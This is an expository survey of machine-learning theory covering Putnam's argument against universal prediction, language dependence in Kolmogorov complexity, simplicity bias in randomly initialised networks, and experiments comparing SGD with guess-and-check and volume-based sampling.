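The guarantee is strong when there are many observations. If a sequence consists only of zeros, for instance, the probability that the mixture gives to a 1 falls towards zero as the sequence gets longer. After only a few observations, such as f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, the guarantee barely constrains the prediction, which depends instead on the weights the learner started with.

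### Putnam's argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalise inductive reasoning, but the argument applies to any predictor p that a computer can run. We can build a sequence on which p fails by choosing, at each step, a bit to which p gives a probability of at most one half. If p always gives a 90% chance that the next bit will repeat the last one, for example, the sequence alternates forever and p is wrong every time. A computer can generate the sequence because it can run p, but p's loss is at least one bit at every step, so its total loss grows without limit.

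Another predictor gets this whole sequence right by running p and making the same choice as Putnam's construction, so its program is only slightly longer than p. We could combine p with this rival in a mixture, but the mixture would be a new computable predictor, and the construction would give a sequence that defeats it too.

A mixture of all computable predictors succeeds on every computable sequence, because it contains a perfect predictor for each one. By Putnam's argument, such a mixture can't be computable. The difficulty is in listing its members, because some programs run forever without producing the next probability, and no general method can identify all of them in advance.

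Solomonoff and Levin avoided this difficulty by admitting programs that may stop producing output. The probabilities of 0 and 1 can then sum to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that the output ends. They also gave up exact computation. Running more programs for longer gives a rising lower bound on the probability that the mixture assigns to a whole sequence. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio of two rising estimates can go up or down. The approximations converge on the right prediction, but we never know how close they are.

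Anyone who wants to use the method has to stop approximating at some point. Sterkenburg argues that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. He concludes that no universal prediction method exists. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is only an ideal, but think that approximations can still be useful. A computer can run all programs in parallel and halve a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. This approximation competes with every predictor that is both short and fast, although the extra running time grows exponentially with the length of the predictor's program. This guarantee is narrower than the original. Researchers have since trained neural networks to imitate approximations to Solomonoff induction.

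### Changing the language

The definition of K refers to a fixed programming language. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that for every x

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

To prove this, we write an interpreter for B in language A and put it in front of the shortest B program for x. The result is an A program that outputs x, and c is the length of the interpreter. Shen compares this to a self-extracting archive, which contains the compressed file and the program that unpacks it. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov thought that the complexity of a text such as *War and Peace* had a single value for practical purposes.

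The constant matters little for a text as long as *War and Peace*, but for short data it can determine which hypothesis counts as simpler. Suppose that in language A the line f(x) = x takes 20 bits and the cubic that also fits the three examples takes 60. In language B, the program "1" outputs the cubic, and "0" followed by any A program does what that program does in A.

| | Language A | Language B |
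|---|---|---|
| K of the line | 20 bits | 21 bits |
| K of the cubic | 60 bits | 1 bit |
| Odds with prior weights of 2^(−K) | About a trillion to one for the line | About a million to one for the cubic |

Both functions fit the examples, so these are also the posterior odds. A learner that considers only these two functions is almost certain that f(0) = 0 if it uses A and that f(0) = 9 if it uses B. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because switching from A to B adds at most one bit to any complexity, and switching back can add roughly the 60 bits that A needs to define the cubic.

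If two hypotheses differed by several thousand bits, this change of language would not alter which one is simpler. But functions on the 19 numbers can't differ by that much in A if A can list their outputs efficiently, because a complete list takes only about 81 bits. A constant of 60 bits can therefore change most of the ranking.

Language B looks rigged, as "grue" does, and an obvious response is to allow only natural languages. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* states that the constant is of reasonable size for reasonable universal computers, but "reasonable" is hard to define. One proposal would require the language to have a short interpreter in some reference language, though *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this only moves the choice to the reference language. Averaging over languages doesn't solve the problem either. *Hierarchical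 Solomonoff Induction* gives weights to the universal computers, but including all of them leaves the set of possible priors over sequences unchanged.

Another response, from Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), is that the influence of the language fades as data accumulate. They accept that for any short sequence and any continuation, some universal computer predicts that continuation, but they suggest putting existing knowledge in front of the data so that the sequence is never short. If we fix two languages and let the sequence grow, the complexities per bit they assign to it do converge. But Sterkenburg notes that the complexities can differ by any amount if we fix the sequence first and then choose the languages.

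*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this response conflicts with the usual defence against Putnam. Convergence is a property of the full mixture, which nobody can compute. If its defenders propose a computable approximation instead, Putnam's argument applies to it, and they lose the guarantee that different starting points lead to the same predictions.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring complexity relative to everything the learner already has access to, much as K(x|y) is relative to y. In their example, a reader without a copy of *Hamlet* needs the whole text or a compressed version, while someone who has memorised the play needs only the title. On this view, language B is a poor choice for us because nothing we have access to gives the cubic a short name. They prove that a rival can beat this version of Solomonoff induction by a large margin only if its program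 contains information about the data that the learner did not have. This makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but simplicity then depends on the learner.

### Every prior favours short descriptions in some language

We can also start from a prior and construct a language to match it. If a hypothesis h has prior probability P(h), we give it a code word of −log₂ P(h) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Since the probabilities sum to one, we can always choose the code words so that none is the beginning of another.

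In the earlier Bayesian example, the prior was 0.6 for the line, 0.3 for the step function and 0.1 for the cubic. Their code words then have 1, 2 and 4 bits, for example 0, 10 and 1100, and the learner appears to favour short descriptions. If we swap the priors of the line and the cubic, their code words swap too, and the learner still appears to favour short descriptions. Even the uniform prior over all 19^19 functions fits this pattern, because every function gets an 81-bit code word and so they all count as equally simple.

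The same freedom exists for complete prediction methods. Sterkenburg points out that for any computable method, we can choose a universal computer and a resource limit that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. If we may choose the language after seeing what a learner prefers, the statement that it prefers simple functions can't be false. The Occam explanation is therefore informative only if it also holds under a measure chosen independently of the learner. An experiment can at least avoid the circularity by fixing a measure, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, before examining which functions the networks compute.

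## Do neural networks favour simple functions before any training?

Researchers can find out which functions an architecture favours without training it. They give a network random weights, record the function it computes and repeat this many times. The network has seen no examples, so any preference must come from the architecture and from how the researchers drew the weights.

### From random weights to functions

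In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) define the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings can give the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others.

Even a single unit with random weights is more likely to compute a simple function. Suppose the unit outputs 1 if wx + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, where x is 0 or 1, and we draw w and b uniformly between −1 and 1. The unit can compute four functions. "Always 0" and "always 1" each have a probability of 3/8, while "copy x" and "reverse x" each have a probability of 1/8. The constant functions are more common because b affects both outputs and w affects only one. If b is positive, for example, the unit outputs 1 when x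 is 0, and also when x is 1 unless w is below −b.

For a whole network, let θ stand for all the weights together and p(θ) for the probability density from which we draw them. The prior over functions is

P(f) = ∫ 1[θ gives f] p(θ) dθ,

where 1[θ gives f] equals 1 if the network with weights θ computes f, and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the share of weight settings that give f. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing weights at random and counting how often each function appears.

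The coding theorem gives a reason to expect simple functions to be common. It concerns random programs in a general-purpose language, and an ordinary network is much more limited than that. But the upper bound that Dingle and colleagues derived also covers limited processes. For the parameter-function map, it reads

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

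The reasoning resembles the proof of the coding theorem. A program could run the process on every possible input, count how often each output appears and give the common outputs short code words. An output with a probability of 1/1,000 would get a code word of about ten bits. Anyone with this code word and a description of the process can reproduce the output, so if the process is simple, its common outputs must be simple too.

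Valle Pérez and colleagues set out the main conditions. The description of the process and of the size of its input must be short compared with the complexity of the outputs. Several inputs must also lead to the same output, or the probabilities can't differ. A program that copies its input, for instance, is simple but gives every output the same probability. The bound implies that if some outputs are much more probable than others, the probable ones are simple, but it doesn't prove that a process is biased. It is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still have a very low probability.

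### A first test on seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one yes-or-no output. The units used ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. As with the seven switches earlier, each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The researchers checked that the network can express almost all of them.

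If all these functions were equally likely, a sample of ten billion random networks would almost certainly contain no function twice. In the actual sample, some functions came up again and again. The frequencies closely followed a formula with no adjustable parameters, in which the r-th most common function has a probability of

1 / (128 ln 2 × r), or about 1 / (89r).

The formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the thousandth most common about one in 89,000. If it holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can confirm only about the first ten orders. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and drawing the weights from a different distribution changed the overall pattern very little.

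The researchers also looked at how a four-layer convolutional network with random weights labels 1,000 photographs from CIFAR10. The more probable labellings were again simpler, as measured by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed around the images.

These results support the first premise of the Occam argument, at least for untrained networks. They don't show that the bias causes networks to generalise. Showing that would require similar networks with a weaker bias for comparison, but changing the spread of the weights in ReLU networks hardly changes their bias.

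### Weakening the bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, obtained such networks by replacing ReLU with tanh, whose S-shaped curve maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. With small weights, similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. With large weights, most units sit near one end of their range, and a change to one input can flip many of them, so similar inputs soon produce unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit only doubles its output, which helps explain why the spread of the weights matters so little in ReLU networks.

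The networks had ten layers of 40 units and the same seven inputs. The researchers drew the weights from a bell curve, varied its standard deviation σ_w from 1 to 8, and estimated the priors from 10^8 random draws. At σ_w = 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, the bias was much weaker, but the researchers estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

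They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. For each target, they trained 1,000 networks from different random starting weights. On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 networks made considerably more errors than the σ_w = 1 networks. The σ_w = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the function the σ_w = 1 networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

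An advantage of 10^25 is too small because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The table compares two hypothetical priors. In the strong one, each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability. In the weak one, halving it takes two extra bits. The figures are relative weights, not yet rescaled to sum to one.

| Complexity K | Number of functions | Strong prior: each function | Strong prior: all together | Weak prior: each function | Weak prior: all together |
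|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2^20 | 2^−20 | 1 | 2^−10 | 2^10 |
| 70 bits | 2^70 | 2^−70 | 1 | 2^−35 | 2^35 |
| 120 bits | 2^120 | 2^−120 | 1 | 2^−60 | 2^60 |

Under the weak prior, any particular 20-bit function is 2^50 (about a quadrillion) times as likely as any particular 120-bit function. But there are so many more 120-bit functions that, as a group, they are 2^50 times as likely as the 20-bit ones.

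Suppose the target has a complexity of 20 bits and the learner sees 64 examples. A typical complex function fits them all by chance with probability about 2^−64, so roughly 2^56 of the 120-bit functions fit. Under the strong prior, their combined weight is 2^56 × 2^−120 = 2^−64, which is negligible compared with the target's 2^−20. Under the weak prior, their combined weight is 2^56 × 2^−60 = 2^−4, while the target has 2^−10, so the learner is 64 times as likely to choose one of these complex functions as the target.

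The real networks behaved similarly. At σ_w = 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, as in the strong prior. At σ_w = 8, a random network was far more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one, and training did not overcome this.

In another experiment, with 100 training inputs, the researchers discarded every learned function whose complexity was above a chosen limit. Results were best when the limit equalled the target function's complexity. As they raised the limit, the error of a learner that favoured none of the allowed functions grew in proportion. The error of the σ_w = 1 networks hardly changed, because they almost never learned complex functions anyway.

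### Predicting what trained networks learn

Mingard and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks find. If a function is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, it fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, a function with two errors among the 128 inputs fits about 37% of the time. A function with 32 errors fits about once in 100 million. Averaged over training sets, the posterior probability of f is therefore roughly proportional to

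P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m.

There are too many functions to calculate this for each one, so the researchers grouped them by complexity. At each level K, they took the five functions with the fewest errors and averaged their values of (1 − ε)^m. They multiplied this average by P(K), the total prior probability of all functions at that level. Then they compared the predictions with the complexities of the functions that 1,000 trained networks learned.

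The predictions matched the main features of the results for three targets, for different training set sizes and for both values of σ_w. Averaging over one, five or 50 functions at each level made little difference. The match is good evidence that the prior matters, because the predictions use only the prior and the target. Worse generalisation alone would be weaker evidence, since a larger σ_w also changes how training proceeds, and that could have been the cause. However, the method can't forecast performance on a new problem, because we need to know the target to find the functions with the fewest errors. It also assumes that SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, which needs separate evidence.

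The researchers found a similar pattern with CIFAR10, a set of photographs, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In fully connected tanh networks that fitted all their training images, test error rose with σ_w and with the number of layers. For MNIST, they also showed that a larger σ_w made complex labellings more likely under random weights. These systems are too large for the full Bayesian calculation, so the argument here relies on their resemblance to the small system.

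Mingard and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why large networks generalise at all. They treat why some networks generalise better than others as a separate question, and they expect biases from training to contribute a lot to models such as GPT-4.

### Random language models

Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same bias in transformers that generate text. They replaced the trained weights of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, with random ones. They then generated a million sequences of ten tokens (units of text, such as words or parts of words), with new random weights for each sequence. They allowed only two different tokens, so there were 1,024 possible sequences.

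Here, the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest pattern that produces it by repetition. A sequence of ten zeros has a complexity of 1, and 0101010101 has a complexity of 2. The random models generated low-complexity sequences exponentially more often than high-complexity ones. They could also predict the next token when the sequence was simple.

On sequences of 100 tokens, the average effect was tiny. The table gives the mean complexity of 100,000 sequences from each source.

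| Source of the sequences | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, random weights | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, random weights | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

With this many sequences, the difference between 98.36 and 98.00 can't be due to chance, but it is very small compared with the effect of training. The average may understate the bias, though, because it would also fall by 0.36 if about one sequence in 270 repeated a single token throughout, which coin flips would practically never do. Goldblum and colleagues also found a bias towards simple number sequences in GPT-3, but that model had already been trained.

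### Which components produce the bias?

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, dispute the idea that neural networks in general favour simple functions. They built many kinds of network with random weights and evaluated each on a regular grid of inputs. With two inputs, this gives a greyscale image of the function. They measured each function's complexity by its average frequency when broken down into waves, its average degree when broken down into polynomials, and a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

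| Component | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low complexity at any depth and any size of weights |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine instead of ReLU | Complexity rises steeply with depth and with the size of the weights |
| Layer normalisation (rescales the values in each layer to a standard range) | Removes the effect of the size of the weights |
| Residual connections (add a layer's input to its output) | Very low complexity at any depth |
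| Gating (multiplies internal signals by each other) | Higher complexity, even with ReLU |
| More units per layer | No effect |

Width does not affect the simplicity bias, although a wider network can express more functions. This fits the finding that capacity explains little about generalisation. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and it was practically useless even after training.

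A bias towards simplicity can also be a disadvantage. In one task, networks had to add up several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and decide whether the remainder after division by M was at most M/2. The smaller M is, the more often the answer changes as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved the version with M = 10. With M = 7 and M = 4, they could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions when the researchers multiplied the input to each activation function by a suitable constant. The harder versions needed larger constants, which shift the bias towards complex functions. But some activation functions failed at every setting, so the right level of complexity is not enough by itself.

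Attention lets each token in a transformer draw on information from other tokens. It multiplies internal signals together, which tends to raise complexity, while layer normalisation and residual connections lower it. Teney and colleagues generated sequences of 100 tokens from GPT-2 with random weights, always choosing the most probable next token. With the standard design, the sequences were relatively simple. Changing the activation function to ReLU made them simpler still, while tanh or sine made them more complex.

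The first premise of the Occam argument is therefore about the architectures that people use, not neural networks in general. Teney and colleagues suggest that components such as ReLU became popular partly because their bias suits real data. This is plausible, but their experiments compare components and can't show why engineers adopted them.

### The problem of parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A very short program, `sum(x)%2` in Python, computes it for inputs of any length. Parity also has fairly low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Its outputs for all 128 seven-bit inputs, listed in counting order, form a string with 13 blocks, while 128 coin flips usually have more than 18. Each additional input bit doubles the length of the string but adds only two blocks. With 20 input bits, parity has 39 blocks and a random function has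 more than 50,000.

Even so, standard networks generalise poorly on parity. A short program is therefore not enough to make a function easy for a network to learn, so the first premise needs a more suitable measure of simplicity. This result is consistent with the bound on P(f), which allows simple functions to be rare.

One way to define simplicity is as low sensitivity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measures sensitivity as the probability that flipping a randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the output. This probability is 0 for a constant function, about 1/2 for a random function, and 1 for parity, where every flip changes the output.

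Simplicity could also be measured by the length of the shortest logical formula for a function. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the functions their random networks computed most often tended to have short formulas. The length depends on which formulas we allow. In disjunctive normal form (DNF), a formula lists the cases in which the output is 1, and each case is a condition such as "the first bit is 1 and the third is 0". The parity function, which outputs 1 when the input has an odd number of ones, needs a separate case for each such input, because no two of them can share a condition.

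The table compares five functions of seven bits on these measures.

| Function | Lempel-Ziv blocks | Sensitivity | Cases in the shortest DNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The last bit | 3 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Parity of the last three bits | 6 | 0.43 | 4 |
| Parity of all seven bits | 13 | 1 | 64 |
| A typical random function | More than 18 | About 0.5 | Fewer than 64 |

Full parity is simpler than a typical random function by Lempel-Ziv complexity, but no function of seven bits is more complex than parity by the other two measures. Those two measures fit better with the difficulty networks have with parity.

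### Sensitivity in transformers

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. They gave both random weights and estimated the sensitivity of the functions the networks computed, mostly on strings of 20 bits. When they drew the weights from a wide range, transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity much more often than LSTMs. With the smaller random weights that engineers normally use, both had low sensitivity, but that of the transformers was somewhat lower.

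The researchers also trained both types on sparse parities, where the label depends only on the parity of a few bits. With four relevant bits out of 40, the sensitivity is only 0.1. On sparse functions like these, transformers generalised almost perfectly even when 10% of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs fitted the noise and did poorly on new strings. On full parity, recurrent networks such as LSTMs do better than transformers. Different architectures therefore have different biases, and no single ranking of functions by simplicity can describe them all.

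Some transformers can compute parity, so the trouble they have with it must lie at least partly in learning. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn that a simplified transformer can't compute parity if it has a fixed number of layers and each attention step looks at only one position. But real transformers spread their attention over many positions, and researchers have since constructed ones that compute parity.

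Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must sit in a steep minimum, where small changes to the weights sharply increase the error. In their experiments, the steepness grew with input length for parity but not for majority (whether most of the bits are 1). According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), the transformers that fit sensitive functions occupy only a small volume of weight space. Randomly drawn weights would therefore rarely produce such functions, which connects Hahn and Rofin's result to the prior over functions.

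The same source mentions a 2025 study that extended the measure of sensitivity to inputs other than bits and found that lower sensitivity was associated with flatter minima and more robust models. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that functions in which many bits interact, such as parity, also require larger weights.

### The size of the weights

We can also define a function's complexity as the smallest weight norm of any network that computes it. The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's weights, for example as the sum of their squares. Many engineers use weight decay, which pushes the norm down by shrinking the weights a little at each training step.

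Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one kind of network this measure is closely tied to program length. As K(f) grows without limit, the smallest norm, in suitable units, approaches

K(f) / log₂ K(f).

A function with a complexity of a million bits would need a norm of about 50,000. The theorem assumes a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly and has unlimited working memory. It also assumes that every weight is a whole multiple of some fixed step, so each non-zero weight adds at least one unit to the norm.

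One half of the proof turns a network into a program. If the network has N non-zero weights, a program can list them, using about log₂ N bits to record the position of each, so the program is about N log₂ N bits long. The other half turns a program into a network. The pattern of zero and non-zero weights can store the program's text at about log₂ N bits per non-zero weight, and a small fixed part of the network runs it.

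A looped network can compute parity by going through the bits and flipping a stored value at each 1, which takes only a few weights however long the input is. A network with a fixed number of layers can't do this. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to most of the networks in the experiments above, although Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that links weight norm to circuit size in non-looped networks. The theorem also holds only in the limit of very complex functions. For functions of seven bits, the fixed part of the network could outweigh everything else.

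The theorem is about the network with the smallest norm, which training may not find and random draws may not favour. Musat considers looped networks of growing size with independent random weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network runs without producing an output. Neither case readily gives the universal prior of Solomonoff induction, though Musat leaves open whether the first might produce a useful prior over programs.

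## Does the preference come from the architecture or from gradient descent?

Sampling a network's weights at random shows which functions its architecture favours, but engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which may also favour some functions over others. Researchers disagree about how much the architecture and SGD each contribute to generalisation.

### Two accounts and a test

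According to the volume hypothesis, most of the weight settings that fit the training examples also predict well on new inputs. Any search that fits the examples will then probably find a setting that generalises, and SGD is just a fast way to search. According to the rival account, settings that generalise may be rare among those that fit, and SGD selects them. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, reports a widespread belief that gradient-based training tends to find solutions that generalise well.

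A procedure called guess and check can distinguish the two explanations. It repeatedly draws random weights and keeps only the networks that label every training example correctly. These networks are a random sample of all the weight settings that fit the training data. If networks trained with SGD have about the same test error as this sample, the architecture explains the preference. If they have lower test error, SGD has added a bias of its own.

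In Bayesian terms, guess and check finds a function f that fits the training set S with probability

P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Each success takes 1/P(S) draws on average. Someone who labelled images by tossing a coin would get 16 right once in 65,536 attempts and 32 right once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes, guessing 30 labels correctly would take about 10^30 attempts. A network biased towards simple functions often needs fewer, but the cost still grows exponentially with the number of examples. Researchers have therefore had to use tiny training sets or estimate the volumes indirectly.

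### SGD and Bayesian sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a million fully connected ReLU networks to tell even from odd digits in MNIST. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and started from different random weights. Training used 10,000 images and stopped once the network fitted all of them. Mingard and colleagues identified the function each network had learned by its labels for 100 test images, which allows 2^100 (about 10^30) different functions, and counted how often each function appeared.

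For the Bayesian side of the comparison, the researchers drew a million functions from the posterior of a Gaussian process that approximates an infinitely wide version of the network. They used this approximation because guess and check would never have fitted 10,000 images.

The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each method's results. Their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average function that fits the training set has a probability of about 10^−30. The researchers found similar correlations, some weaker, for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), for an LSTM on film reviews, and for several variants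 of SGD. They concluded that the prior is the main source of the bias, and that the choice of optimiser and its settings has a smaller effect.

The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10^30 suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the match amounts roughly to both methods getting the same images wrong about equally often. That is still good evidence, because SGD could have tended to get quite different images wrong. A more serious objection, from Peleg and Hein's *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), is that the approximation assumes infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks.

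### Guess and check on a few images

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested networks of finite width. They first showed that bad solutions exist, by using SGD to train networks to fit 11 examples and fail on five test examples. Ordinary training doesn't reach such solutions. To test whether SGD is the reason, they also trained networks by methods that use no gradients, including guess and check. They report that, with small training sets, these methods reached test accuracies comparable to SGD's. They proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this.

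Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced the result to the starting weights. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. For each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fitted all 16 images. When they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiments, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which scales the starting weights according to the size of each layer, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, but guess and check didn't improve.

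The reason is that rescaling a ReLU network's weights changes the size of its output scores but not which class has the highest one. Guess and check looks only at classifications, so the scale makes no difference to it. But SGD follows the gradient of a loss, and for two classes the size of the gradient is

1 / (1 + e^z),

where z is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the other's. At z = 1 this is about 0.27, and at z = 20 it is about two billionths. Large starting weights give large scores, so SGD practically stops as soon as it classifies the training images correctly, even if the boundary between the classes runs right next to some of them.

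Peleg and Hein also criticise how the earlier study compared networks. Chiang and colleagues grouped networks by loss before comparing their test errors. Because scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing any classification, they first divided each network's output by a measure of the size of its weights. Peleg and Hein show that this measure isn't comparable between networks of different widths. Among networks with the same loss, guess and check seemed to improve with width when they used this measure, but seemed to get worse when they divided instead by an estimate of how steeply the output responds to changes in the image. They therefore rely mainly on plain test accuracy, which doesn't need this correction.

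On that measure, with training sets of up to 32 images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR10, wider networks generalised better when trained by SGD, but width made little difference under guess and check. So the benefit of width came from SGD. Extra depth made generalisation worse under guess and check, and worse or no better under SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted every training image, and SGD improved almost all of them. With so few examples, the well-generalising solutions that SGD finds must occupy only a small part of the volume of parameter space that fits the training images.

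The effects of width and depth may not carry over to other systems. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, in which a learner builds one matrix by multiplying several others, much as a network stacks layers. It proves that guess and check generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as their number grows. The second result is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed with depth.

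### Evidence for volume from simulated physics

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, studied a small network that had to separate points on a spiral, using a method from physics that can measure regions of weight space far too rare to find by guessing. Entropy here is the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss or test error. Among the weight settings that fitted the training data, those that took up the most volume had very high test accuracy.

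Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks. They treated the weights as particle positions and the training loss as energy, and used molecular simulation to estimate the volume that each combination of training loss and test accuracy occupies. At low training loss, solutions in the regions with the most volume generally gave better test results than those SGD reached. This goes beyond the volume hypothesis because it implies that random sampling would generalise better than SGD. But the advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one example it disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

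Two methods that reach the same test accuracy may still have found different kinds of solution. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled from high-volume regions with networks trained by AdamW, a common relative of SGD, on arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. After both had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks still scored about 95% on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

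### Between 30 and 600 examples

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the results conflict because the training sets differed in size. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images, and Yang and colleagues mostly used more. Pakman and colleagues trained networks on 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to study the sizes in between, with equal numbers of images from each of the ten classes.

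They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, which makes the number of possible networks finite. Their base model had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights, so there were 2^75,958 possible networks. A deeper model had an additional convolutional layer, and a wider one had about twice as many weights. For each model, the researchers estimated g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. A random walk that flipped weights freely would almost never reach perfect training accuracy, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which steers the walk away from common combinations:

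1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every combination of A and Q.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (typically three to nine) and measure the accuracies of the new network.
3. Move to the new network with probability g(old) / g(new), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay at the old one.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor, initially about 2.72, and record a visit to it.
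5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the walk has visited all combinations about equally often. Then clear the record of visits, replace the factor with its square root and continue, until the factor is almost exactly 1.

Suppose the current combination has an estimate of 1,000 and the proposed one 4,000. The walk accepts the move a quarter of the time, but it always accepts the reverse move. If one combination really contains four times as many networks as another, random flips lead to it more often, and the lower acceptance rate cancels this out. The walk therefore visits the combinations equally often only when their estimates are in the right proportions.

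The researchers limited the walk to networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell within a ten-percentage-point range around the peak. They ran several walks in parallel on overlapping parts of this region, and the longest run took 645 hours. Among networks with no training errors, the number fell steeply on either side of the most common test accuracy, so a network drawn at random from this group would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it.

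The table compares this test accuracy with that of gradient-based training. Full-batch gradient descent uses every training example at each step, while SGD uses small batches. Each cell gives percentages for the base, deeper and wider models, in that order.

| Training set | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 images | 28.5 / 29.5 / 30.9 | 58.7 / 55.2 / 59.5 | 55.9 / 46.2 / 58.0 |
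| MNIST, 300 images | 66.6 / 70.5 / 68.7 | 83.2 / 78.8 / 84.1 | 78.3 / 77.0 / 83.6 |
| MNIST, 600 images | 75.0 / 72.9 / 77.1 | 88.5 / 85.5 / 89.0 | 81.7 / 80.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 images | 31.7 / 32.4 / 33.4 | 58.8 / 53.6 / 61.2 | 56.3 / 49.9 / 59.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 images | 62.1 / 61.5 / 62.0 | 76.5 / 72.8 / 77.5 | 69.4 / 67.6 / 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 images | 67.3 / 65.6 / 68.1 | 76.4 / 71.0 / 79.6 | 75.7 / 72.4 / 79.8 |

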